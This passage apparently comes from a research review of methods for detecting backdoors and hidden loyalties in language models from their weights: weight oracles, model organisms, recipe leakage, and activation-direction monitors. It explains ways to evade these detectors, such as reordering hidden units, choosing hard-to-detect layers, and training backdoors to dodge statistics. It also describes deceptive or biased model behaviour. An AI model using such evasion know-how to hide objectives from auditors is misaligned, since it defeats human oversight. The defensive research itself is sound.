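*Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trains a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read the weights of tiny transformers with about 2,000 parameters. A small learned layer converts each row of a weight matrix into one token for the reader, with a tag that identifies the matrix, so the weights are not printed as text. Unlike the readers trained on weight changes, this one needs no base model for comparison.

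They first trained the reader to predict a transformer's output from its weights and an input. When the reader had to compute a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy stayed at 45 per cent, about what it could score by ignoring that block's weights. They then divided the calculation into five steps. In each step, the reader multiplies one weight matrix by the current values, and ordinary code applies the non-linear functions and normalisation, then passes the result on. Accuracy on new transformers rose to 99 per cent.

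For auditing, they trained an oracle to answer 17 kinds of question about a transformer's weights, such as whether it has dead neurons. The training set contained about 4,400 transformers, many with deliberate faults but none with a backdoor. To test a new transformer, they asked the oracle 13 of the questions, scored each answer for how suspicious it was, and averaged the scores. This average detected one standard kind of backdoor with an AUC of 0.93 and a mixture of four kinds with an AUC of 0.81. The table shows the results for each kind in the mixture and compares the oracle with the best of the hand-made statistics.

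| Kind of backdoor | AUC of the best statistic | AUC of the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the trigger at the start | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to evade the hand-made statistics | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Trained 50 times more weakly | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The oracle was more robust to a change of attack and, unlike all the classifiers in earlier sections, didn't need labelled trojans. But at the setting that caught 94 per cent of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20 per cent of clean transformers. The evasive backdoors targeted the hand-made statistics, not the oracle, so an attacker with a copy of the oracle might evade it more often.

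The oracle probably doesn't work out what a transformer does. When Kabra and colleagues started its training from the reader that had learned to simulate transformers, its AUC on the mixture fell from 0.81 to 0.73. They conclude that it detects statistical side effects of backdoors rather than their mechanism.

### How long is a printed model?

Kundu found that 13,586 network weights, written to three decimal places, filled 91,000 characters, or 62,900 of Claude's tokens (4.63 per weight). Writing each weight as a whole number of thousandths reduced this to 2.63 tokens per weight.

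| Weights | Tokens with three decimals | Tokens as whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 580,000 | 330,000 |
| 1 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

Written to three decimals, at 3,000 characters to a page, the smaller network's weights would fill about 280 pages and the larger one's about 2.2 billion. At the $4 per million input tokens that Kundu paid, reading a trillion weights once in the shorter format would cost about $10 million. A bigger problem than cost is that the reader has to combine numbers that are far apart. A single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would take 44 million tokens, so a million-token prompt could hold only about 2 per cent of it.

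Without tools, accuracy fails long before that. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained small networks on simulated patients to predict deaths after a brain haemorrhage. They planted an artificial relationship in each network, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it recovered the two-value relationship in one of three runs. Astra wrote in its replies that it couldn't carry out all the calculations it had planned, so it had worked out the network's behaviour near one typical patient and assumed the same held for everyone else.

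A language model can sometimes identify a poisoned network after reading only a small fraction of its weights. The two 190-million-parameter models in Goworek and colleagues' test would take up well over a billion tokens if printed in full. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model than Astra, read only about 10 million tokens before a run reached its limit. It still picked the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. Reading so little works if the evidence is in an obvious place, such as the embeddings of unused tokens, but nobody knows where to look for a hidden objective.

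Weight Oracles feeds in one row per token, which saves a lot of space, but Kabra and colleagues expect this to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. They haven't tested whether compressing the weights would preserve the signs of a backdoor.

### Letting the reader calculate

One remedy is to leave the weights in a file and have the language model write code to analyse them. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Takehi and colleagues already did this in their experiments on language models. Astra read printed weights only in the experiments on small networks.

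Liu and Yang then measured how much a calculation tool helps by letting Astra run code on the patient networks, the largest of which had 38,401 weights. Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks without one. But it did just as well when the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions. Instead of reading the weights, Astra was using the tool to run ordinary experiments, varying the inputs and recording what changed.

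The equality may not extend to trojans. These networks had at most 20 inputs, and each planted relationship affected many patients, so a systematic search was bound to find it. A search for a rare trigger in a language model could fail, so the weights could supply information that experiments miss.

The best-known result from Takehi and colleagues also came largely from experiments. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, mainly by stopping it from repeating itself until it ran out of space. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) traced how Astra did this. The prompt had mentioned looping as a possible fault. Astra inspected Qwen's answers, wrote pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and used them to find a direction in the activations that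 corresponded to looping. It then edited the weights to counteract that direction. An auditor could use the same method, but only to look for a behaviour they already suspected.

Code can also analyse a model's weights without running it. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the middle layers of three language models with about 7 million parameters each and asked which attention heads copy earlier text. Astra multiplied certain weight matrices and listed exactly the heads that measurements had identified. In Kundu's replication, Claude's list included the head that measurement had identified in all 15 runs. The size of the analysed model matters much less with this method, because the code does the multiplication and the language model reads only the result.

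Human researchers had published this calculation years earlier. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University suggests that Astra's abilities probably come from training on such work. The calculation works because copying has a simple, known form in an attention head's weights. None of these studies offers a comparable calculation for detecting a loyalty.

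## Where would the labelled examples come from?

Researchers can calculate which attention heads copy text because they know what copying looks like in the weights. Nobody knows what a hidden objective looks like there, so a classifier would have to learn from models known to have one and models known to lack one. For trojans in small networks, competition organisers could supply both trojaned and clean examples because they trained every network themselves. TrojAI alone produced more than 16 such challenges, according to Huster and colleagues. No comparable collection exists for frontier models.

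### Missing positives and uncertain negatives

No frontier model has been publicly confirmed to have a planted loyalty. Frontier models do misbehave in ways nobody planned, but it is hard to tell which cases involve a hidden objective. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the same problem for strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that nobody can evaluate a detector without examples confidently labelled as deceptive or honest, and that the field lacks them.

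Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that assesses loan applications. Its developers rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to conceal its bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of harsher wording. To decide how to label it, someone would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts. Smith and colleagues expect such investigations to be difficult in general.

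Finding clean examples is a less obvious problem. Certifying that a frontier model has no hidden objective would require a method that can rule out every such objective, and auditors with that method wouldn't need the classifier. A long record of good behaviour isn't enough, because a model with a well-hidden objective would have one too. Suspicious behaviour isn't proof of a hidden objective either. When Lamerton and Roger checked samples by hand, they confirmed the planted behaviour in 40 per cent of 20 samples from their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. But under extreme prompts, the untouched model of the same size produced loyal-looking answers 70 per cent of the time.

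A developer could assume that today's frontier models are clean and label them accordingly. If the classifier then flagged one, nobody would know whether the model had a hidden objective or the classifier was wrong. And if several developers had trained their models on the same poisoned web pages, the classifier would learn to treat the resulting trojan as a feature of clean models.

### How many models would it take?

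Suppose that someone did collect 10 clean and 10 trojaned models, and that 100 million of their weights had nothing to do with the trojan. We can rank the 20 models by the value of any one of these weights. The trojaned models can occupy 184,756 different sets of ten places in the ranking, all equally likely. In two of these, they take either the top ten places or the bottom ten, so the weight separates the two groups perfectly. The expected number of weights that do this by chance is

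100,000,000 × 2 / 184,756 ≈ 1,080

Linear weight classification keeps only the 1,000 most informative weights, and all of them could be coincidences. Adding models quickly reduces the expected number of perfect coincidences, to about 1.3 with 15 models of each kind and close to zero with 20. But a model with a trillion uninformative weights would still have about 15 perfect coincidences with 20 models of each kind.

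Testing the classifier on new models would expose these coincidences, but showing that its false-positive rate is low takes many clean models. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the probability that n clean models produce no false alarms is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 299. An auditor who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore needs to test 299 clean models if there are no false alarms, or 473 if there is one.

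Published tests are much smaller. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, the later version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) report no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each of three model families. For any one family, that result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 6 per cent. Lelle had four clean adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and even no false alarms among four would be compatible with a rate of up to 53 per cent.

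These limits also assume that the clean models are independent. If we used 300 copies of one model, fine-tuned on the same data with different random seeds, we would learn a lot about that way of training but little about others. Far fewer than 300 independently trained frontier models exist.

The false-positive rate matters because hidden objectives are probably rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have hidden objectives, and a detector catches 97 per cent of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean models. It would flag 97 models with hidden objectives and 198 clean ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. If the false-positive rate were 6 per cent, that share would drop to 14 per cent. It would be hard to distinguish these rates by testing on 50 clean models, since a 2 per cent rate would produce about one false alarm and a 6 per cent rate about three.

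### Model organisms as a substitute

Researchers address the shortage by training model organisms and labelling each one with the objective they meant to give it. These labels are only approximate, because training doesn't always produce the intended objective. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes organisms trained to serve one of three authorities: the grader that scores their answers, OpenAI's leadership, or the user. When asked, the organism trained to serve the user said it served the grader in 5 per cent of answers and the leadership in 7 per cent. Earlier versions sometimes failed to side with the user because they reasoned that system instructions outrank a user's. Nothing in their training data taught that reasoning, which reflected priorities the original model already had.

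Smith and colleagues question whether a model trained to lie intends to deceive. Ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does, so the model may have learned only a reflex. Training it to conceal the lie makes it a more realistic example but harder to label, because researchers can no longer check the label by asking the model. They could train the model to hold a belief that also affects its other behaviour and check for those effects, but this limits which beliefs they can use.

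Even a correctly labelled organism may be unrealistically easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examined 33 organisms built on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others gave harmful advice, played a game about a secret word, or had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

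For each organism, Minder and colleagues fed 10,000 random web texts to the model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They averaged δ over the texts for each of the first five tokens, using a layer halfway through the model. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages still revealed its topic. When they translated the averages into tokens, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 were relevant to the topic, depending on the type of organism and the model. When they added the averages back into the model's activations as it generated text, the output resembled its fine-tuning data.

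An AI agent that had these results and could also send five prompts to each model identified the broad objective of 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent without the results identified 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The relative gap was wider for details, such as the particular false facts. Answers about these received one of the two highest grades for 30 per cent of organisms with the results and 1 per cent without them.

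These traces are in activations, but both models receive the same text, so the difference in activations must come from the difference in weights. A classifier that reads weights might pick up the same traces, though Minder and colleagues didn't test one. If it did, its results on model organisms would overstate how well it would work on a frontier model. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, and a weaker trace after training for a broader specialism.

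They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its error by leaning towards baking whatever the input is about. They tested this by replacing the activations' component along δ with the original model's values. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, as expected. Two of the three models also did better on ordinary text, which supports the explanation.

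Adding just one unrelated document for every ten about the false facts significantly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2 out of 5. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, which may partly explain why the traces were weaker.

### How the training method changes the result

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that ambiguity in *The Model Organism Lottery* by comparing organisms that showed the same behaviour about equally often. They gave each version of two models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They taught each quirk in seven ways, and nearly all the versions of a quirk showed it at rates that matched to within six percentage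 points.

Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model. In the seventh, the researchers repeated a stage of the original post-training with preference data they had altered to contain the quirk, which is closer to how a developer's model might acquire one. They also trained clean models of the other family to imitate an organism's answers, and these "students" learned the quirk.

To measure how easy the quirks were to find, the study used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

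| How the organism acquired its quirk | Average share of attempts that identified it |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Altered data in the original preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating an organism trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating an organism trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating an organism given extra preference training | 6.0% |

A detector's score can therefore depend heavily on how someone made the model organism, even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained organisms are easier to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style. A student model learns from its teacher's ordinary answers, so it may not pick up that style. The source of the training data also affected the score, even with the same quirk and training method. Reordering the data had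 little effect, although the researchers tested this only on the baking quirk.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the quirks harder to find. With equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the oracle's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results, possibly because Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to keep the quirks equally strong, whereas in the earlier experiment the quirks weakened as more unrelated data was added.

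Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, proposed judging organisms on whether they show the planted behaviour, keep the original model's general abilities, and produce answers and activations that look natural. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Preference training preserved more of the model's medical accuracy than supervised fine-tuning did. Mixing in general conversations made the organisms' written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons. In one set of organisms, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning used bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against mixing in general conversations without another reason to do so, while Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated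 data as possible.

More natural organisms weren't always harder to audit. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, a tool that translates activations into words revealed quirks more clearly in the ones that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among the medical organisms, the tool revealed racial bias more clearly in those that had kept more medical accuracy, but it revealed gender bias less clearly in those that had kept more conversational ability. All these results are correlations.

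The best organisms came from moving the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the organism's. In one example, an organism's medical accuracy and written reasoning moved closer to the original model's as q fell. The organism kept its bias at q = 0.8, but the bias became too weak at 0.6 and below.

This makes the organism behave more naturally, but it wouldn't give a weight-space classifier a more realistic example. The new weight difference, q(W₁ − W₀), is the old one multiplied by a constant. Linear weight classification divides each tensor's difference by its standard deviation, so q cancels and the classifier receives the same numbers as before. The concentration, stable rank and entropy of the singular values don't change either. For example, singular values of (10, 1, 1, 1) become (8, 0.8, 0.8,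 0.8), and the largest is still 77 per cent of the total. Researchers who want realistic examples for a weight-space classifier will need to check the weights as well as the behaviour.

### Learning the recipe instead of the objective

A classifier can use any difference between the two groups in its training set to tell them apart, and the objective may not be the easiest difference to find. Suppose researchers make 200 loyal models by fine-tuning on synthetic documents and 200 clean ones by fine-tuning on chat transcripts. A classifier could label all 400 correctly by recognising the effect of synthetic documents, without learning anything about loyalty. This report uses the term "recipe leakage" for this problem, because the way each model was made reveals its label.

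Holding out some of the 400 models at random wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same shortcut works on them. Swapping the recipes would.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Score if the classifier learned the objective | Score if it learned the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | Synthetic documents | High | High |
| Clean | Chat transcripts | Low | Low |
| Loyal | Chat transcripts | High | Low |
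| Clean | Synthetic documents | Low | High |

Both classifiers would have an AUC of 1.0 on the first two rows. On the last two, the classifier that learned the objective would still have an AUC of 1.0, while the one that learned the recipe would have an AUC of 0.

The perfect results of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues leave this question open. The trojaned adapters in their test set had the same two kinds of trigger and the same range of poisoning rates as those in the training set. The clean test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used in training. The test and training adapters differed in their random seeds, so the test measures whether the detector recognises new adapters made in the same ways as those it was trained on.

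All the adapters also changed layer 21, where detection happened to be easy. On a combined 0-to-1 measure of how well clean and trojaned adapters separate, layer 21 scored 0.79, while layer 9, which an attacker could choose instead, scored 0.07.

The threshold in Lelle's detector worked for only one adapter rank, but that problem was easy to see and correct. A classifier might just as easily respond to the learning rate, the length of training or the style of the data, and an auditor would often not know any of these.

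### Tests for recipe leakage

The most direct test is to hold out whole recipes. If researchers have made loyal models with six recipes, they can train the classifier on models from five, test it on models from the sixth, and repeat this until each recipe has been held out once. The worst result matters more than the average, since an attacker can choose the recipe. In experiments on PADBench, holding out one attack at a time lowered the AUC only slightly for some attacks and drastically for others.

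Clean models need as much variety as loyal ones. If the clean examples are untouched or lightly trained, a classifier can succeed by detecting any strong fine-tuning. Researchers should include harmless fine-tuned models whose weight changes and new behaviours are as strong as those of the loyal models. A good control for a secret loyalty would be a model that favours a company just as strongly but openly admits it. Szablewski and colleagues adjust training until behaviours match in strength, which could help to make such pairs.

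Researchers can also compare the classifier's scores on the clean models alone. If those trained on synthetic documents consistently score higher than those trained on transcripts, the classifier is responding to the training method. A separate team can also build the test models without telling the classifier's developers how. A team that builds both the training examples and the test models will often repeat its own habits without meaning to, such as using a favourite learning rate or the same language model to write all its data.

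Given these tests, we should count examples by recipe rather than by model. Five hundred adapters made from two recipes provide plenty of evidence about random seeds but only two examples of recipes. By the earlier calculation, we would need about 300 harmless recipes, not 300 models, to show that fewer than 1 per cent of harmless recipes cause false alarms.

### Could enough variety solve the problem?

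Synthetic examples may not have to be realistic if they are varied enough. A classifier trained on models made with one recipe can rely on that recipe's peculiarities. If loyal and clean models both come from dozens of recipes, with no recipe more common in one group, those peculiarities stop predicting the label. The classifier then has to use something else that the loyal models share, if they share anything.

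The best evidence for this comes from introspection adapters. Shenoy and colleagues made most of their training models by prompting the original model to behave in a certain way, then fine-tuning on its answers. The adapter also worked on AuditBench, whose makers used two methods to teach models behaviours and two to train the models to deny them. More varied training data helped up to a point.

This is transfer between recipes, which a weight-space classifier would need. But an introspection adapter runs the changed model, so its success doesn't guarantee that a classifier reading only weights would transfer as well. There were also few recipes compared with the number of models, since many of the training models were built the same way.

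A student model can learn to imitate any existing model organism, which adds variety without repeating a full post-training process. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including such students as difficult test cases. They made 96, but these students had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks.

Nearly all these recipes add the behaviour to a finished model in a short burst of training, and more variety of the same kind won't change that. Even the more realistic method of Szablewski and colleagues changed only one stage of post-training. They expect behaviours acquired earlier to be harder to detect, because the signal would be more spread out and more entangled with everything else the model learned. A population meant to represent frontier models would have to include objectives that formed during pretraining or long reinforcement learning, which are the most expensive to make.

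Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to the ones that matter. They object that nobody can currently test this, because the test requires the same confidently labelled examples that were unavailable for training. A developer might still investigate a model that such a detector flagged, but delaying a release because of the flag alone would be harder to justify.

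## What can be done when there is only one model of its kind?

A large and varied collection of labelled models is of little use if the audited model can't be compared with them. A frontier model often has its own architecture, and its developer can afford to train it only once.

Comparable models give a classifier a shared coordinate system, so entry k in the list of weights plays the same role in every model. They also provide a reference to subtract, which removes what the models have in common, and they show how much a measurement varies among ordinary models. Suppose the largest singular value of a weight difference makes up 31 per cent of the total. If 50 clean models averaged 20 per cent with a standard deviation of 3, then 31 per cent would be well outside the normal range. Without the clean models, there would be no way to tell whether 31 per cent is high.

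Parts of a single network can sometimes be compared with each other to find an abnormal one, as with the image trojans that make one row of the final weight matrix stand out from the others. But this works only because the rows should look alike, and nobody knows which parts of a language model without a hidden objective should look alike.

### Moving a classifier to another architecture

A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds. Adding a fourth hidden unit brings the total to 17. A linear classifier trained on networks of the smaller size has 13 coefficients, and there is no rule for matching them to the larger network's 17 weights. *CrossGMN* (2026) treats the two architectures as separate weight spaces whose hidden units can be reordered independently, in 3! = 6 ways for the smaller network and 4! = 24 for the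 larger. Frontier models can also differ in number of layers, type of attention and vocabulary.

Summary statistics such as singular values avoid the mismatch, since we can compute them for a matrix of any size. Their normal values still vary between models, which is why the LoRA detectors needed new labelled adapters for each model family.

Some newer classifiers accept several architectures. Earlier methods required every model to have exactly the same architecture, but Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, adapted one method to mixed collections. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) reports better transfer to larger architectures absent from training, but says such transfer is poorly tested because the usual benchmarks contain small networks of one type or a few similar types. The collections listed in *A Survey of Weight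 Space Learning* (2026) include 3,900 two-layer networks and more than 1.7 million versions of a three-layer image classifier, all far smaller than a frontier language model.

### The comparisons a developer still has

A developer auditing its own model can make several comparisons that an outsider usually can't.

| Compare the target with | What this can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
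| Earlier checkpoints | Roughly when a behaviour appeared | Which of the many changes in that period caused it |
| The pretrained base | Everything that later training changed, including an insider's tampering | Anything the base already contained |
| Parallel branches of the same run | What one branch's data or settings added | Anything the branches inherited or both learned |
| Smaller models of the same family | Whether similar data produces the behaviour at a smaller size | Weight-by-weight differences, or behaviour that only the larger model learned |
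| New fine-tunes of the target | What known changes look like in this model's weights | What the target contained beforehand |

A developer may try several versions of post-training on one base model, producing parallel branches. If an insider tampered with the data for one branch, subtracting another branch's weights would remove much of the effect of the legitimate training the two share. Several clean branches would also show how much the weights vary without tampering, although a developer may have only a handful.

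Checkpoints from pretraining provide limited information about hidden objectives. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 checkpoints while training on 100 trillion tokens, and an attacker has scattered 250 poisoned documents evenly through the data. Each interval between checkpoints covers 100 billion tokens, and only about one interval in four contains a poisoned document. Even in those intervals, the change in weights would come almost entirely from ordinary learning.

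Researchers also compare checkpoints by their features, which are directions in the activations that tend to represent recognisable ideas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, says it can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning caused a feature found in the fine-tuned model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that apparent differences between two models can partly come from how researchers trained the tool that extracts the features.

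### Making a local population

A developer can create labelled examples by fine-tuning one model many times. The fine-tunes share its architecture and ordering of hidden units, so their weight differences are directly comparable.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on example answers.) From each model they made fine-tunes that complied with harmful requests, fine-tunes that refused them, and fine-tunes for harmless tasks such as mathematics. They averaged the weight differences of the harmful group to get a reference point μ_C. A second reference point, μ_N, gives equal weight to the refusing and harmless groups. To score an unknown fine-tune of the same model, they find the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that make this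 approximation as close as possible:

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is then

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

For example, γ_C = 0.3 and γ_N = 0.9 give a score of 0.25. The score describes where the weight difference lies between the two reference points. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful.

When Bao and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples from 0 to 100 per cent, the scores ranked the fine-tunes almost perfectly by that share, with rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992. They also trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one to comply and the other to refuse. The score separated the two kinds with an average AUC of 0.988, so it reflected what the models learned to do and not just the subject of the requests. Four to eight reference fine-tunes of each type were enough, and each used only 64 training examples, so a developer could probably make such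 a set even for a very large model.

The method depends heavily on having the right references. On models with a backdoor that produced toxic answers, its average AUC was 0.232, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Adding 24 reference fine-tunes with the same backdoor raised the average to 0.721, but results ranged from 0.56 on one base model to 0.99 on another. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, whereas frontier models also go through reinforcement learning.

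### Why new fine-tunes can't label the original

A developer could build a local population by fine-tuning many copies of one starting model. Fine-tunes of a trusted pretrained base could help judge the changes that post-training made to the target, and fine-tunes of the finished target could help judge later changes, such as an update or a customer's adapter. Neither set would provide labels for what was already in the starting model.

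To see why, suppose the target's weights are W + h, where h is the part due to a hidden loyalty. Fine-tune i has weights W + h + δᵢ, and subtracting the target leaves

(W + h + δᵢ) − (W + h) = δᵢ

The subtraction removes the loyalty from the data. Without the subtraction, h is present in every example, whether labeled "loyal" or "clean", so it can't help a classifier tell them apart.

The developer could add a second loyalty to some of the fine-tunes and train a classifier to recognise it. That classifier might also recognise the original loyalty if the two changed the weights in similar ways. But to isolate h and test it, the developer would need a copy of the target without the loyalty, and with that copy would have little need for the classifier. Introspection adapters have a milder version of this problem, since they reported behaviours already in the base model much less often than behaviours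 added later.

A loyalty planted in pretraining is the hardest case because the pretrained base already contains it, so the base can't serve as a clean reference. The only weights from the run that are certain to be clean are the random initial ones, and subtracting those leaves everything the model has learned. Another developer's base model may be clean, but its weights are in different coordinates, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted from the target's directly. Retraining the target on better-filtered data would provide a proper comparison if the filtering worked, but it would require a second frontier training run.

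### Monitoring the directions that fine-tuning added

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) describes a method that needs no labelled models because it takes its range of normal values from ordinary inputs. It requires only the fine-tuned model, its base and a large set of everyday conversations.

If a matrix receives the activations a, fine-tuning changes its output by ΔW·a. Singular value decomposition splits this change into separate parts:

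ΔW·a = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ · a) uᵢ

Here vᵢ is an input pattern that the change responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of the response. Zhong and Raghunathan expect the directions with the largest singular values to correspond to the main behaviours that fine-tuning introduced. In each layer, they take the top 20 output directions from the attention block's output matrix and the top 20 from the feed-forward block's last matrix. Both matrices add their output directly to the activations that pass from layer to layer.

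They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For every token, they measure the cosine similarity between the model's activations and each direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical), and record the lowest and highest values for each direction. If a direction's values ran from −0.12 to 0.18 on ordinary conversations, a later token with a value of 0.41 would trigger an alarm, and the range would widen to include it.

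We can work out a limit on the false-alarm rate. If n conversations come from the same source, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t ranges, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. Llama 2 7B has 29 monitored layers with 40 directions each, and separate ranges for the user's and the model's tokens bring the total to 2,320. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is about 10 per cent. The actual rates were below 1 per cent, probably because an unusual conversation tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

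The trojans in the main tests made versions of Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The figures are from the latest version of the paper.

| Training method and trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% for each | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, any one of three words | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one word, or two words together | 100% for each | 0.56–0.59% |
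| Full fine-tuning, either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.81% | 0.70% |

False alarms on MMLU, a set of exam questions, stayed below 0.4 per cent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak LoRA result to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations and so look normal to the monitor. When they trained a new model with rare words instead, the share flagged before the model began its answer rose from 27 to 53 per cent, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only from 67 to 70 per cent. Common words therefore don't seem to fully explain the weak result, although the new model was also somewhat incoherent.

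The method worked less consistently on behaviour that wasn't tied to a fixed string. In three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or suppress harmful content, it flagged between 36 and 95 per cent of the relevant completions.

These are percentages of conversations, not models. The monitor can stop a trojan the first time someone uses it, but until then it doesn't show whether a model has one. Bao and colleagues adapted the method to classify whole models and got average AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.66 for detecting harmful fine-tuning. They had to apply it to the query and value matrices, the only ones their adapters changed, so their results don't test the original design.

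### What the method found in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to explore OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three publicly released models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest values for every direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what each group had in common.

All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Llama had the most directions related to mathematics, and only Qwen had any related to politics. Qwen also had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama.

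OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could compare their results with it. The method picked up Midjourney prompts even though they made up only about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples in the samples examined, so it can detect a small part of the training. But political content made up 1.7 to 3.7 per cent and produced no political direction. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the political examples may not have changed the model's behaviour. The summaries can also leave out relevant topics. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations summarised, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, but the other eight covered unrelated subjects and the short summary didn't mention politics.

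An auditor can find only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so a trojan will go undetected if none of the million conversations contains its trigger. For the monitor, by contrast, the trigger must be absent during calibration, because otherwise it becomes part of the normal range.

The method is also much less reliable without a base model. Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the full weights of the five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning, instead of the weight differences. At a false-alarm rate of about 10 per cent, they flagged every triggered completion for two models, but only 45, 43 and 7 per cent for the others, and the last figure is no better than chance. These trojans came from fine-tuning, and a trojan that formed during pretraining might be even harder to separate from everything else in the weights.

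### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, removed the need for conversations by translating the directions into tokens. Their best method multiplies each direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change in one layer affects the final output, then lists the tokens the direction promotes most.

They tested it on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five kinds of backdoor. One made the model mention whales whenever the prompt was about classical music, and another made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. In 11 of 12 settings, a token naming the planted behaviour appeared in the top ten of a list. This is promising for detecting loyalties to a named principal, but the researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to spot it among many lists from every layer without knowing the word in advance.

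Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to evade the methods. Training a backdoored model to behave like its base on ordinary text hid the backdoor from comparisons of activations and outputs, but barely affected the best weight-based method. Reordering the hidden units left the model's behaviour unchanged but made the weight difference large in every direction, which hid the backdoor from weight comparisons. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that an auditor could notice such reordering because the difference is unusually large, but this doesn't reveal the backdoor.

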